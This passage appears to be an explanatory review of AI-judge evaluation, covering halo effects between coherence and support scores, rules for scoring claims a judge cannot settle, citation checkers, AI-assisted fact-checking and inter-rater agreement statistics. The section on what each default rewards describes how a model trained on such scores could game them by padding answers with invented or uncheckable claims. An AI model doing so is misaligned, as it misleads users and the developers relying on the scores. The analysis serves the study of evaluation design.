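The paper's headline figure of more than 90% comes from only one of the three DeepSeek results. The paper also gives an average of about 55%, which seems to include a result of 0% that Feuer and colleagues obtained after converting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking. The other eight results, which are for individual verdicts, average about 62%.

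Some of the unexplained variation may have harmless causes. If the software could not extract a score from a judge's output, it recorded no preference, which adds noise. The prompt also asked judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question's subject, and a single formula for all questions would miss those differences in weight. But if the five scores are nearly the same for each pair of answers, the weights should matter little, because any weighted average would come out about the same.

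A developer who looks only at the final ranking could easily miss all of this. After the verdicts were combined into a ranking, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Combining many comparisons cancels much of the noise in individual verdicts, so the ranking can be stable even when the rubric barely explains the verdicts themselves.

### How coherence can pay for missing support

A combined score can be misleading even when the separate scores are accurate. When coherence and support are weighted equally, an answer that scores 5 for coherence and 1 for support gets the same average as one that scores 3 on both. The halo effect makes this worse, as the invented scores below for the bread answers illustrate.

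Suppose that a judge who knows some food science would, without any halo, give answer A (drying) 5 for coherence and 1 for support, and answer B (starch) 3 for coherence and 4 for support. Answer B wins by 3.5 to 3. Now suppose that halo pulls each support score a fraction h of the way towards the coherence score:

reported support = support + h × (coherence − support)

Answer A's support score becomes 1 + 4h and answer B's becomes 4 − h. The averages are then:

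answer A: (5 + 1 + 4h)/2 = 3 + 2h

answer B: (3 + 4 − h)/2 = 3.5 − 0.5h

The two answers tie at h = 0.2, and answer A wins above that. At h = 0.5, answer A wins by 4 to 3.25 even though its support score is lower, at 3 against 3.5 for answer B. Answer A's support score has risen enough for its coherence to make up the difference.

Halo of this kind has the same effect as shifting weight from support to coherence. If the formula gives support a weight of w and coherence the rest, the effective weight of support is w(1 − h). With h = 0.5, an "equal" average is effectively 25% support and 75% coherence. Answer B wins only if the effective weight of support is above 40%. At h = 0.5, a rubric could restore B's lead by giving support a weight of more than 80%, but if h were above 0.6, no weight would be high enough.

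Some ways of combining the scores can withstand more halo than others:

| Rule | Level of h at which answer A overtakes answer B |
|---|---|
| Average the two scores | Above 0.2 |
| Multiply the two scores | Above about 0.3 |
| Require at least 3 for support, then average | 0.5 |
| Rank by support alone | Above 0.6 |

The halo's direction matters as much as its size. If the support score moved towards the coherence score and the coherence score moved equally far towards the support score, the average would stay the same. If only the coherence score moved, answer B's lead would grow. The ranking is at risk when an impression of coherence influences the support score, and a judge without sources is especially prone to this because coherence is the quality it can assess directly.

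None of these studies measured h. When Hu and colleagues changed facts, content mostly affected judgments of style rather than the reverse, but their judge could compare each text with its source.

### Scoring each quality in a separate call

If scores influence each other because a judge gives them all at once, asking for them separately should reduce that influence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this as part of an audit of 12 AI judges from four providers, using 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays were practice answers for Brazil's ENEM school exam, which scores five writing competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between a judge's five scores after a statistical model accounted for differences between essays, between competencies and in judges' strictness.

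Six of the cheaper judges scored the same essays twice, first with all five competencies in one call and then with a separate call for each. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli preregistered the main study but added this test later and describes it as exploratory. Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, because separate calls introduce separate random errors, which would weaken the correlation on their own.

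A judge can assess a student's grammar and argument from the essay itself, but whether a factual answer is supported depends on evidence that may not appear in the answer. Scoring support in a separate call would stop the judge from adjusting that score to match a coherence score it had just given, but the judge would still be reading the same polished prose with no evidence to check it against.

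Other results suggest that separate calls are only a partial remedy. Hu and colleagues put just one criterion in each prompt, and damage to one quality still affected the scores for others. When Feuer and colleagues had criteria scored one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed the same. They concluded that asking for all the scores together had not caused the problems they found.

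### Do AI judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the judges show a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. The judges' average halo was 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, while the human raters averaged 0.148 on two sets of English essays. The difference of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria, and either of these differences could affect the halo measure.

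Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores for each set together. The result reversed:

| Essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, but the measure is too unstable to show that AI judges have less halo than people. The human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the AI judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a preregistered plan.

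### Using separate raters

A stricter separation is to have different people, or different AI judges, score support and coherence. A person who scores only support has no coherence score to stay consistent with. Hosking and colleagues similarly barred workers who marked errors from joining the group that gave only overall scores.

Even when separate raters score each quality, they read the same text, so one quality can still affect the score for another. In the same team's experiment with hidden instructions, assertive wording swayed the workers who marked errors, even though a different group rated assertiveness.

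Giving the support rater a plain list of claims instead of the full answer could reduce that effect. The claim that bread goes stale because it dries out would then appear without the confident paragraph around it. The rater could still see if two claims conflicted. But somebody would have to extract the claims accurately, and removing the surrounding text could change what a claim meant.

Using different raters for support and coherence can also skew comparisons if the raters differ in strictness. If different pairs of raters grade different answers, an answer could win because its raters were more lenient. This doesn't happen when the same pair grades every answer, even if one rater is stricter than the other.

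### Scoring support before style

When an AI judge gives several scores in one response, each score it writes can influence the ones after it. If the judge scores support first, its written coherence score can't influence its support score, though the support score could still influence the coherence score. In the bread example, that influence would make answer A's coherence score too low, which would widen answer B's lead rather than reverse it.

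Little evidence supports changing the order. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from workers who had first checked answers for errors with scores from workers who had not. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. The researchers think checking for particular errors primed the workers to give those errors more weight.

Some of the increase would probably have appeared without priming. In the first group, the same people marked errors and gave overall scores, and someone who wrongly thinks an answer contains an error will also tend to score it lower overall. The two groups' average scores also differed little, by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale across four models and a set of reference texts.

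Scoring support first also cannot prevent a first impression, because a rater has to read the answer before scoring anything. The order is still worth changing because it adds no work, but none of these studies directly compared scoring support first with scoring style first.

### Requiring a minimum score for support

When support must meet a minimum score, coherence can't make up for support below that minimum. That is why answer A failed under this rule in the worked example until halo reached 0.5.

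A 3 from one judge may not mean the same as a 3 from another. Sunkavalli's judges all had similar correlations with human scores on the Portuguese essays, between 0.47 and 0.56. But the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the strictest judge's, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Judges that rank essays about equally well can therefore pass very different numbers of them.

Sunkavalli worked out what would happen with a pass mark of 600, taking the human scores as correct. Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting its scores using 100 essays already marked by people reduced this to 10%, but the adjusted judge wrongly passed another 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

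Upgrading the model can also change the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that changed versions without adjusting the pass mark would have seen what looked like a sharp decline in its students' writing.

The same problem affects factual answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. The judge's design rarely affected how often its verdicts were right, but it did affect leniency. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

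Evaluators therefore have to set a minimum score for a particular judge, prompt and model version, using answers of known quality. A minimum score also has the same weakness as the core-first rule, because a judge who believes the drying theory could give the right answer a failing score.

### When coherence is evidence of truth

Judges should not ignore coherence entirely when they score support. An answer that contradicts itself must contain an error, and a judge can spot the contradiction without sources. Ignoring coherence would take away one of the few kinds of evidence judges have. The two scores should therefore be somewhat correlated, and a remedy that removed all correlation would go too far.

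A contradiction proves that an answer contains an error somewhere, but consistency should raise a judge's trust only slightly. Suppose half of a set of answers contain an error, and a fifth of those faulty answers contradict themselves. Among the answers that do not contradict themselves, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, still contain an error, which is only a little below the original 50%.

A contradiction shows that at least one of two claims is false, but not which one. If both concern a side detail, the main point may still hold. Other parts of coherence, such as sentence order and smooth transitions, do not show whether a claim is true. Swapping two sentences, for example, can make an explanation harder to follow without making any of its claims false.

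A rubric can allow for this by counting contradictions under support and leaving order and flow under coherence. The judge can then use a contradiction as evidence without also rewarding smooth prose. Hosking and colleagues made self-contradiction a separate item, and workers still over-reported contradictions in the answers shown under the wrong prompt. Requiring the judge to quote the two conflicting statements would make such mistakes easier to catch.

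## How claims that the judge cannot settle are scored

A rubric for scoring support needs a rule for claims the judge cannot settle, such as the 40% water loss in answers A and D. Without one, each judge has to choose a rule, and two judges who agree on every fact may score the same answer differently.

### Default rules in use

In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues gave their fact-checkers the prompt, the full response and the date it was written, and let them consult outside sources. The fact-checkers marked a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicted it. They marked every other claim "true", including claims on which the evidence was ambiguous or people legitimately disagreed. NewsBench's rates of false claims therefore measure only how often claims were clearly contradicted. The paper also calls true claims "supported" and false claims "unsupported", although a claim can be marked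 "true" without any support.

Other parts of the same benchmark instead exclude some cases from scoring. A filter removes claims too vague to verify before the rest are checked, but a specific claim that nobody can settle still counts as true. The score for the quality of cited sources leaves out responses that cite nothing instead of giving them zero.

Song and colleagues use the opposite default in VERISCORE, where a claim with no match in the search results lowers precision as much as a false one.

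A rubric can also give unsettled claims their own label. Jain and colleagues let raters call a sentence "Unsupported" or "Disputed" as well as "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", but counted both extra labels as "Inaccurate" in their analysis. They also told raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. A rater who found no evidence either way could follow that instruction and choose "Accurate", or choose "Unsupported" because that label seemed to fit, and the two choices led to opposite scores.

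Raters could also choose "Can't confidently assess", though the researchers asked them to avoid it. Choosing it always counted as a mistake, because the trusted label for every sentence was either "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". Under that scoring, a rater who guesses will do better on average than one who admits doubt. A rubric can avoid this by leaving claims marked "cannot assess" out of the score.

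### One answer, three scores

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, of which 6 are supported, 1 is false and 3 are unsettled. Its score depends on the default:

| Default for unsettled claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True unless contradicted | (6 + 3)/10 | 90% |
| Unsupported unless confirmed | 6/10 | 60% |
| Left out | 6/(6 + 1) | 86% |

Each default amounts to a guess about how many of the unsettled claims are true. If s is the number of supported claims, u the number of unsettled claims, n the total and q the assumed share of unsettled claims that are true, then:

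score = (s + q × u)/n

The first default sets q to 1 and the second sets it to 0. Leaving the unsettled claims out gives the same result as setting q to 6/7, the share of settled claims that are supported. That share could be too high for the unsettled claims, because a model may make more mistakes on obscure points, which are also harder to check.

The default for unsettled claims can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a second answer has 7 supported claims, 2 false ones and 1 unsettled one. It scores lower than the first if unsettled claims count as true (80% to 90%) or are left out (78% to 86%), but higher if they count as unsupported (70% to 60%).

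A published result shows how large the effect can be. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about rare neuromuscular diseases using a network of facts linked to papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstracts supported 106 claims, contradicted 2, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 92.

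The paper's headline figure is 99%, which counts the 92 undecided cases as successes. Counting only the claims that the abstract supported would give 53%, and leaving out the undecided cases would give 98%. Some of the undecided cases cited review articles whose abstracts omit details found in the full text. Others cited the wrong paper. For example, a claim about the outlook in Guillain-Barré syndrome cited a paper on a form of myasthenia gravis that affects the eyes.

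Evaluators should therefore report the range, or at least the share of unsettled claims. The 10-claim answer would score "60% to 90%, with 30% unsettled". The width of the range always equals the unsettled share. The range doesn't account for claims that the judge settled incorrectly, so the true share of correct claims could still fall outside it.

### What each default rewards

If a developer trains a model on these scores, the default determines which changes to an answer pay off. The table starts from the same 10 claims:

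| Change to the answer | True unless contradicted | Unsupported unless confirmed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Add an unsettled claim | 91% | 55% | 86% |
| Replace the false claim with an unsettled one | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Remove all three unsettled claims | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Counting unsettled claims as true rewards padding, since even an invented figure raises the score if the judge has no evidence against it.

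Counting a claim as unsupported whenever the judge cannot settle it discourages true details that are hard to find. When no sources are given, the judge can check claims only against its own memory, so this default also rewards a model for repeating what the judge already believes. If the judge believes the drying theory, answer A scores better as a result.

Leaving unsettled claims out of the score is a suitable default for side details because adding one doesn't raise the score. But the model can still raise its score by making a false claim too vague or obscure to check, and an answer with one supported claim and nine unsettled ones would score 100%. Reporting the share of unsettled claims exposes both tactics, though it discourages them only if the training score takes that share into account.

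Leaving out an unsettled core claim makes less sense. If a judge can't tell whether drying or starch explains staling, the remaining claims cover only side details, and a score based on them would be a poor measure of whether the answer is right. The judge should then mark the whole answer as one it cannot assess.

A separate label for unsettled claims has no effect on the reward until someone assigns it a number. Training on the merged labels that Jain and colleagues used would in effect count unsettled claims as unsupported.

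### Judging verifiability from the text alone

A rubric can ask whether a reader could verify the claims instead of whether they are true. To test whether AI judges can assess this from the text, Ahmed and colleagues wrote 36 clinical scenarios about pairs of diseases that doctors can easily confuse. GPT-4.1 answered each scenario in three ways: from memory, with passages from guidelines and abstracts, and with a network of facts and its PubMed citations. Three inexpensive AI judges then scored all 108 answers from 1 to 5 on verifiability and four other qualities.

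In a second round, the judges also received an audit listing the PubMed identifiers in each answer and stating whether each paper existed and belonged to the right medical field. The average verifiability scores were:

| How GPT-4.1 answered | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| With text passages | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| With the network of facts | 4.59 | 4.65 |

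The judges' chance-corrected agreement on verifiability was −0.09 without the audit and 0.89 with it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that, without the audit, the judges scored whether the text looked well referenced.

The scores support that conclusion, but most of the problem was visible without an audit. The rubric required a score of 1 for an answer with no citations, and the answers written from memory contained almost no PubMed identifiers. Claude 3 Haiku still gave every one of those answers a 5. The judges were overlooking missing citations, so the test doesn't show how well they would detect a false PubMed identifier.

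The change in agreement also exaggerates the effect of the audit. Almost all the first-round scores were near the top of the scale, and when scores vary that little, chance-corrected agreement can be close to zero even if judges differ by only a point. In the second round, the judges were also told to give 1 or 2 if the audit found no identifiers and 4 or 5 if most were real and relevant. The second-round agreement of 0.89 therefore partly reflects three judges following the same instruction.

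The audit didn't clearly bring the judges' scores closer to the doctors'. On 72 answers scored by a senior neurologist and a trainee, the correlation between the doctors' and the judges' verifiability scores was 0.30 without the audit and 0.25 with it. The trainee had marked answers down for citing facts that specialists already know. When the researchers used the scores of two senior neurologists on a smaller set, the correlation with the audited judges was 0.73, but they don't report the correlation without the audit for that set.

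Checking a citation can also mean different things, such as confirming that the paper exists or that it is in the right field. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed identifier for every claim, it produced 577 different identifiers. About 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15% to papers in the right field. A judge who checked only that each paper existed would have passed nearly all of them. The 15% is approximate because the researchers identified the field by looking for 30 disease terms in the titles.

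### Giving human raters an AI assistant

A judge who can search for evidence should be able to settle more claims. Jain and colleagues tested how much an AI assistant helps crowd workers who can already search the web. The workers classified 75.1% of sentences correctly on their own, while the AI, which ran its own searches, classified 87.7% correctly.

The AI produced up to 50 usable verdicts on each sentence, and the researchers used the share that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for these sentences:

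| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The percentages are the average accuracy of individual raters, and the 45% can be calculated from the other published figures. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but did much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

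The assistant misled raters despite prominent warnings that its output could be wrong. In a follow-up test, a bonus for accurate ratings didn't reduce their reliance on it. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also lowered raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither misled nor helped raters.

The best overall arrangement used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and gave the other sentences to people who could see the AI's evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the arrangement might work less well on new ones.

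The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, after the pool of raters had practised, their accuracy without assistance rose to 82.7% across the full set. Quoted evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence score made them less accurate.

### When evidence conflicts with the judge's beliefs

An AI judge may disregard evidence even when told to rely on it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 AI judges and four sets of questions. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked the judges to grade against the reference they were given. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

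An answer that named Lehmann should then pass if the reference also named Lehmann, whatever the judge believed. For each reference, the judges graded one answer that matched it and one that did not. The largest falls in accuracy were on science questions:

| Judge | Unrelated replacement: before → after | Plausible replacement: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
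| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so Llama, which scored 36.2%, must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

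The judges' own beliefs appear to explain most of the fall in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer to the question, the fall almost disappeared. Judges also followed a replaced reference more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their beliefs were probably weaker. Larger models were not consistently better at following replaced references, though GPT-5 was barely affected on any of the four sets.

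Changing the prompt helped only partly. On the science questions with unrelated replacements, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, but helped when the replacement was plausible.

The experiment used deliberately wrong references to test whether judges would follow them. Rejecting an absurd reference might be sensible if the judge's job is to find the truth, but in practice the same habit does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. For example, a judge convinced of the drying theory might reject answer B even when given a correct reference about starch. Reference answers would then help least with the judges who most need correcting.

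### Where support begins

Even a judge that follows the evidence has to decide how closely a passage must match a claim to support it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers about scientific research. The most lenient marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to about 18%.

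They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled:

| Checker | Supported claims it rejected | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

The checkers made very different mistakes, but the three that gave continuous scores were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed mainly in how much evidence they required, much as judges in the experiments on explanations differed in how strict they were.

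On 300 citations from the AI answers, those three checkers agreed well on which were supported (0.90 to 0.96) but poorly on which to flag (0.27 to 0.30). Agreement on flagging is calculated for a pair of checkers, as twice the number of citations both flagged divided by the total number of flags from the two. These figures are not corrected for chance.

Different thresholds for flagging a citation could produce this result even if the checkers ranked the citations in the same order. If one checker flags 3 citations in 100 and another flags the same 3 plus 15 more, their agreement on flagged citations is 2 × 3/(3 + 18), or 0.29, while their agreement on supported citations is 0.92. The low figure shows that readers can't compare rates of unsupported citations from two papers without knowing which checker each paper used and what threshold it set. It doesn't by itself show that the checkers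 disagree about which citations are worst.

Human labels can be used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues ran a checker on citations known to be unsupported and chose the score below which a target share of them fell. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, the checker should catch at least 90% of them on average.

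That condition is hard to meet. When the researchers set the threshold using passages that were easy to recognise as irrelevant, the checker caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claims. Resetting the threshold with harder examples brought the checker back to its target, but it also sent more of the sound citations to people for review.

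### What looking things up can settle

Looking up a claim works best when it is specific and a reliable source covers it, as with a claim that a paper exists or that a passage contains a particular figure. In the 10-claim example, confirming two of the three unsettled claims would narrow the range from 60–90% to 80–90%, but the third would still need a default.

Searches often leave many more claims unsettled than that. Song and colleagues had people compare AI claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. More than 40% remained undecided, so the share counted as correct could be 55% or over 97%, depending on whether undecided claims count as wrong or correct by default.

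A source can support a claim and still be wrong, and checking whether the two match won't reveal the error. Goo and colleagues used their preferred checker to decide whether a study's conclusion was yes or no for 843 medical research questions. Its verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.02 with the correct answers. They had expected this because the checker was built for a different task, assessing whether a passage supports a claim.

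For some claims, no source exists yet. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 pairs of research ideas, each consisting of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been better ideas, but finding out would have required running the experiments.

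## How far human raters agree

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but people often disagree with one another. Studies measure agreement between human raters with several statistics, which can give very different figures for the same ratings.

### Five figures for one set of ratings

Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims. Each marks 10 as unsupported, but they coincide on only 4:

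| | Rater 2: unsupported | Rater 2: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsupported | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 1: supported | 6 | 84 |

They give the same verdict on 4 + 84 claims, so their raw agreement is 88%. The common chance-corrected statistics all have the same form here:

corrected agreement = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement, 0.88, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The statistics differ only in their formula for Pₑ. In the formulas below, pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of the first and second rater's verdicts with label j, and πⱼ is that label's share of all verdicts combined. There are k possible labels and N verdicts, of which nⱼ have label j.

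| Statistic | Formula for Pₑ | Pₑ in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Σ pⱼqⱼ | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / N(N − 1) | (20 × 19 + 180 × 179) / (200 × 199) = 0.819 | 0.34 |
| Randolph's kappa | 1/k | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / (k − 1) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.85 |

Fleiss's kappa, which researchers use for three or more raters, sets Pₑ to Σ πⱼ² and would also give 0.33.

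The figures differ because one label is rare. If each rater had marked 50 claims as unsupported and they had still agreed on 88, all the statistics would be 0.76. The 84 claims that both raters approved add little to Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, because raters who approve most claims will often agree by chance. Randolph's kappa does not depend on how often raters use each label. AC1 subtracts very little for chance when raters nearly always give the same label, on the assumption that such raters are seldom guessing.

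None of these choices is simply wrong, but if the purpose is to find unsupported claims, the low figures describe the raters better, since each rater missed 6 of the 10 claims that the other marked. However, Cohen's kappa is unstable when a label is rare. If the raters had marked 5 of the same claims instead of 4, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

Verbal labels for agreement can obscure which statistic was used. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, quotes a common scale on which a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On this scale, the two raters above have fair agreement by Cohen's kappa and substantial agreement by Randolph's. Figures from different statistics should therefore not be compared directly. This includes the 0.64 that Hosking and colleagues report for factual errors, which is an AC1.

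### Whole answers or single sentences

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they rate sentences than when they rate whole answers. They used 100 real patient questions from an online health service, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians, in two groups of three, each rated the answers to half of the questions, so each of the 300 answers had three raters.

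The physicians saw the question and the answer, along with a codebook of definitions and examples. They rated on a five-point scale whether the answer matched current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the question (relevance) and communicated risks. In the other format, they saw the same answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence on the same three qualities, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

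The researchers reduced the ratings to three points: agree, neutral and disagree. They also tried combining the sentence ratings into a single yes or no for each answer. One incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant. The table gives Randolph's kappa, with both scoring methods for sentences:

| Quality | Whole answers | Sentences |
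|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A rater can often check a fact, such as "Isotretinoin is not an antibiotic", without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance is harder to judge because it depends on what a sentence contributes to the answer. In answer B, "In oven starch goes soft" does not explain staling by itself, so one rater might call it irrelevant and another might see it as a necessary first step. Missing information is even harder to judge because no sentence contains it. One physician called the sentence ratings "kind of tricky" because the highlighted text had to be read in context.

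The physicians agreed more on the correctness of sentences than of whole answers, but this may be mainly because they found fewer faults in sentences, not because they found the same ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness averaged about 0.88 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. If these averages are roughly the shares of approving verdicts, raters who approved at random at those rates would reach a Randolph's kappa of about 0.68 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. The physicians' kappas were 0.74 and 0.90.

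Rating individual sentences may still have made the scores fairer. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged each sentence, while the scores for AI answers changed much less. The physicians' answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers confused length with quality. If so, rating one sentence at a time reduced this halo effect.

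Rating individual sentences also took longer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. But scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six, and rating only three took about as long as rating the whole answer.

The idea of rating small units comes from *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). A few earlier studies had rated summaries sentence by sentence, but most had asked for one overall score, and nobody had properly compared the two methods. The team collected ratings of how faithful 120 summaries were to their sources, which were science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, and three judged it in short units, mostly clauses. With the unit method, a summary's score was the share of its units that a rater marked as faithful.

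When raters judged summaries clause by clause instead of as a whole, the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers. Part of this drop comes from averaging over many clauses. If a summary has 20 clauses and a rater has a 10% chance of misjudging each one, many of the mistakes cancel out and the rater's score varies by only about 7 points, even though the rater is no better at judging any particular clause. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters.

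Because those errors cancel out, the overall score is more reliable. With clause ratings, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues could estimate each summarising system's quality more precisely, and the systems ranked in the same order as before. But they studied only faithfulness and warned that their findings might not apply to coherence. The physicians' ratings of relevance suggest that the warning was justified.

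### Experts who can search

The experts who labelled NewsBench, the benchmark of answers about politics and current events, could look claims up. Wilde and colleagues interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and wrote guidelines from the interviews. Subject specialists tried out the guidelines, and the team revised them until agreement stopped improving. At least two specialists then labelled each item in a new test set.

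All the results are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| What the experts judged | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of a cited source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Whether a response was politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Whether a cited outlet was state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Direction of a response's political lean | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |
| Whether a claim was supported | 0.39 | 0.26–0.51 |

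The experts agreed much more on whether a response was neutral than on whether a claim was supported, even though neutrality sounds more subjective. They had a detailed flowchart with named rules and examples for judging neutrality, but had to decide how much evidence was enough to support a claim.

An alpha of 0.39 can occur with fairly high raw agreement. About a fifth of the roughly 300 test claims were unsupported. If the experts used the two labels in about that proportion, a pair of them would have disagreed on about one claim in five.

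The experts also recorded their reasons, from which Wilde and colleagues conclude that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not the facts. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree on whether they amount to "most states". The benchmark's rule that ambiguous claims count as true does not settle this, because the experts must first agree that the claim is ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of this kind.

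Agreement on the type of source, the easier task, rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on the development set after the team clarified its guidelines.

### Three raters on 2,800 hospital answers

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected a much larger set of ratings. They used 100 cases in which a patient or relative had asked about a stay in hospital. For each case, 28 AI systems wrote a short answer based on an excerpt from a clinical note, which gave 2,800 answers. Three medical students rated every answer on three questions, each with three possible labels. The last column of the table follows from the pairwise figures:

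| Question about the answer | All three agreed | Average pair agreed | Fleiss's kappa | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the patient's question? | 40.2% | 58.1% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Does it use evidence from the note? | 66.0% | 76.5% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Does it use general knowledge? | 45.0% | 62.2% | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Which question raters seem to agree on most depends on the statistic. Raw agreement and Randolph's kappa are highest for the use of evidence, but Fleiss's kappa is highest for whether the answer dealt with the question. This is again because the labels are uneven. Raters said "yes" to the use of evidence 82.6% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance.

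Many of the disagreements about whether an answer addressed the question were over whether it did so fully or only partially. When Soni and Demner-Fushman merged "partially" with "yes", the share of answers on which all three student raters agreed rose from 40.2% to 75.7%, and Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The students had mostly agreed on which answers failed completely.

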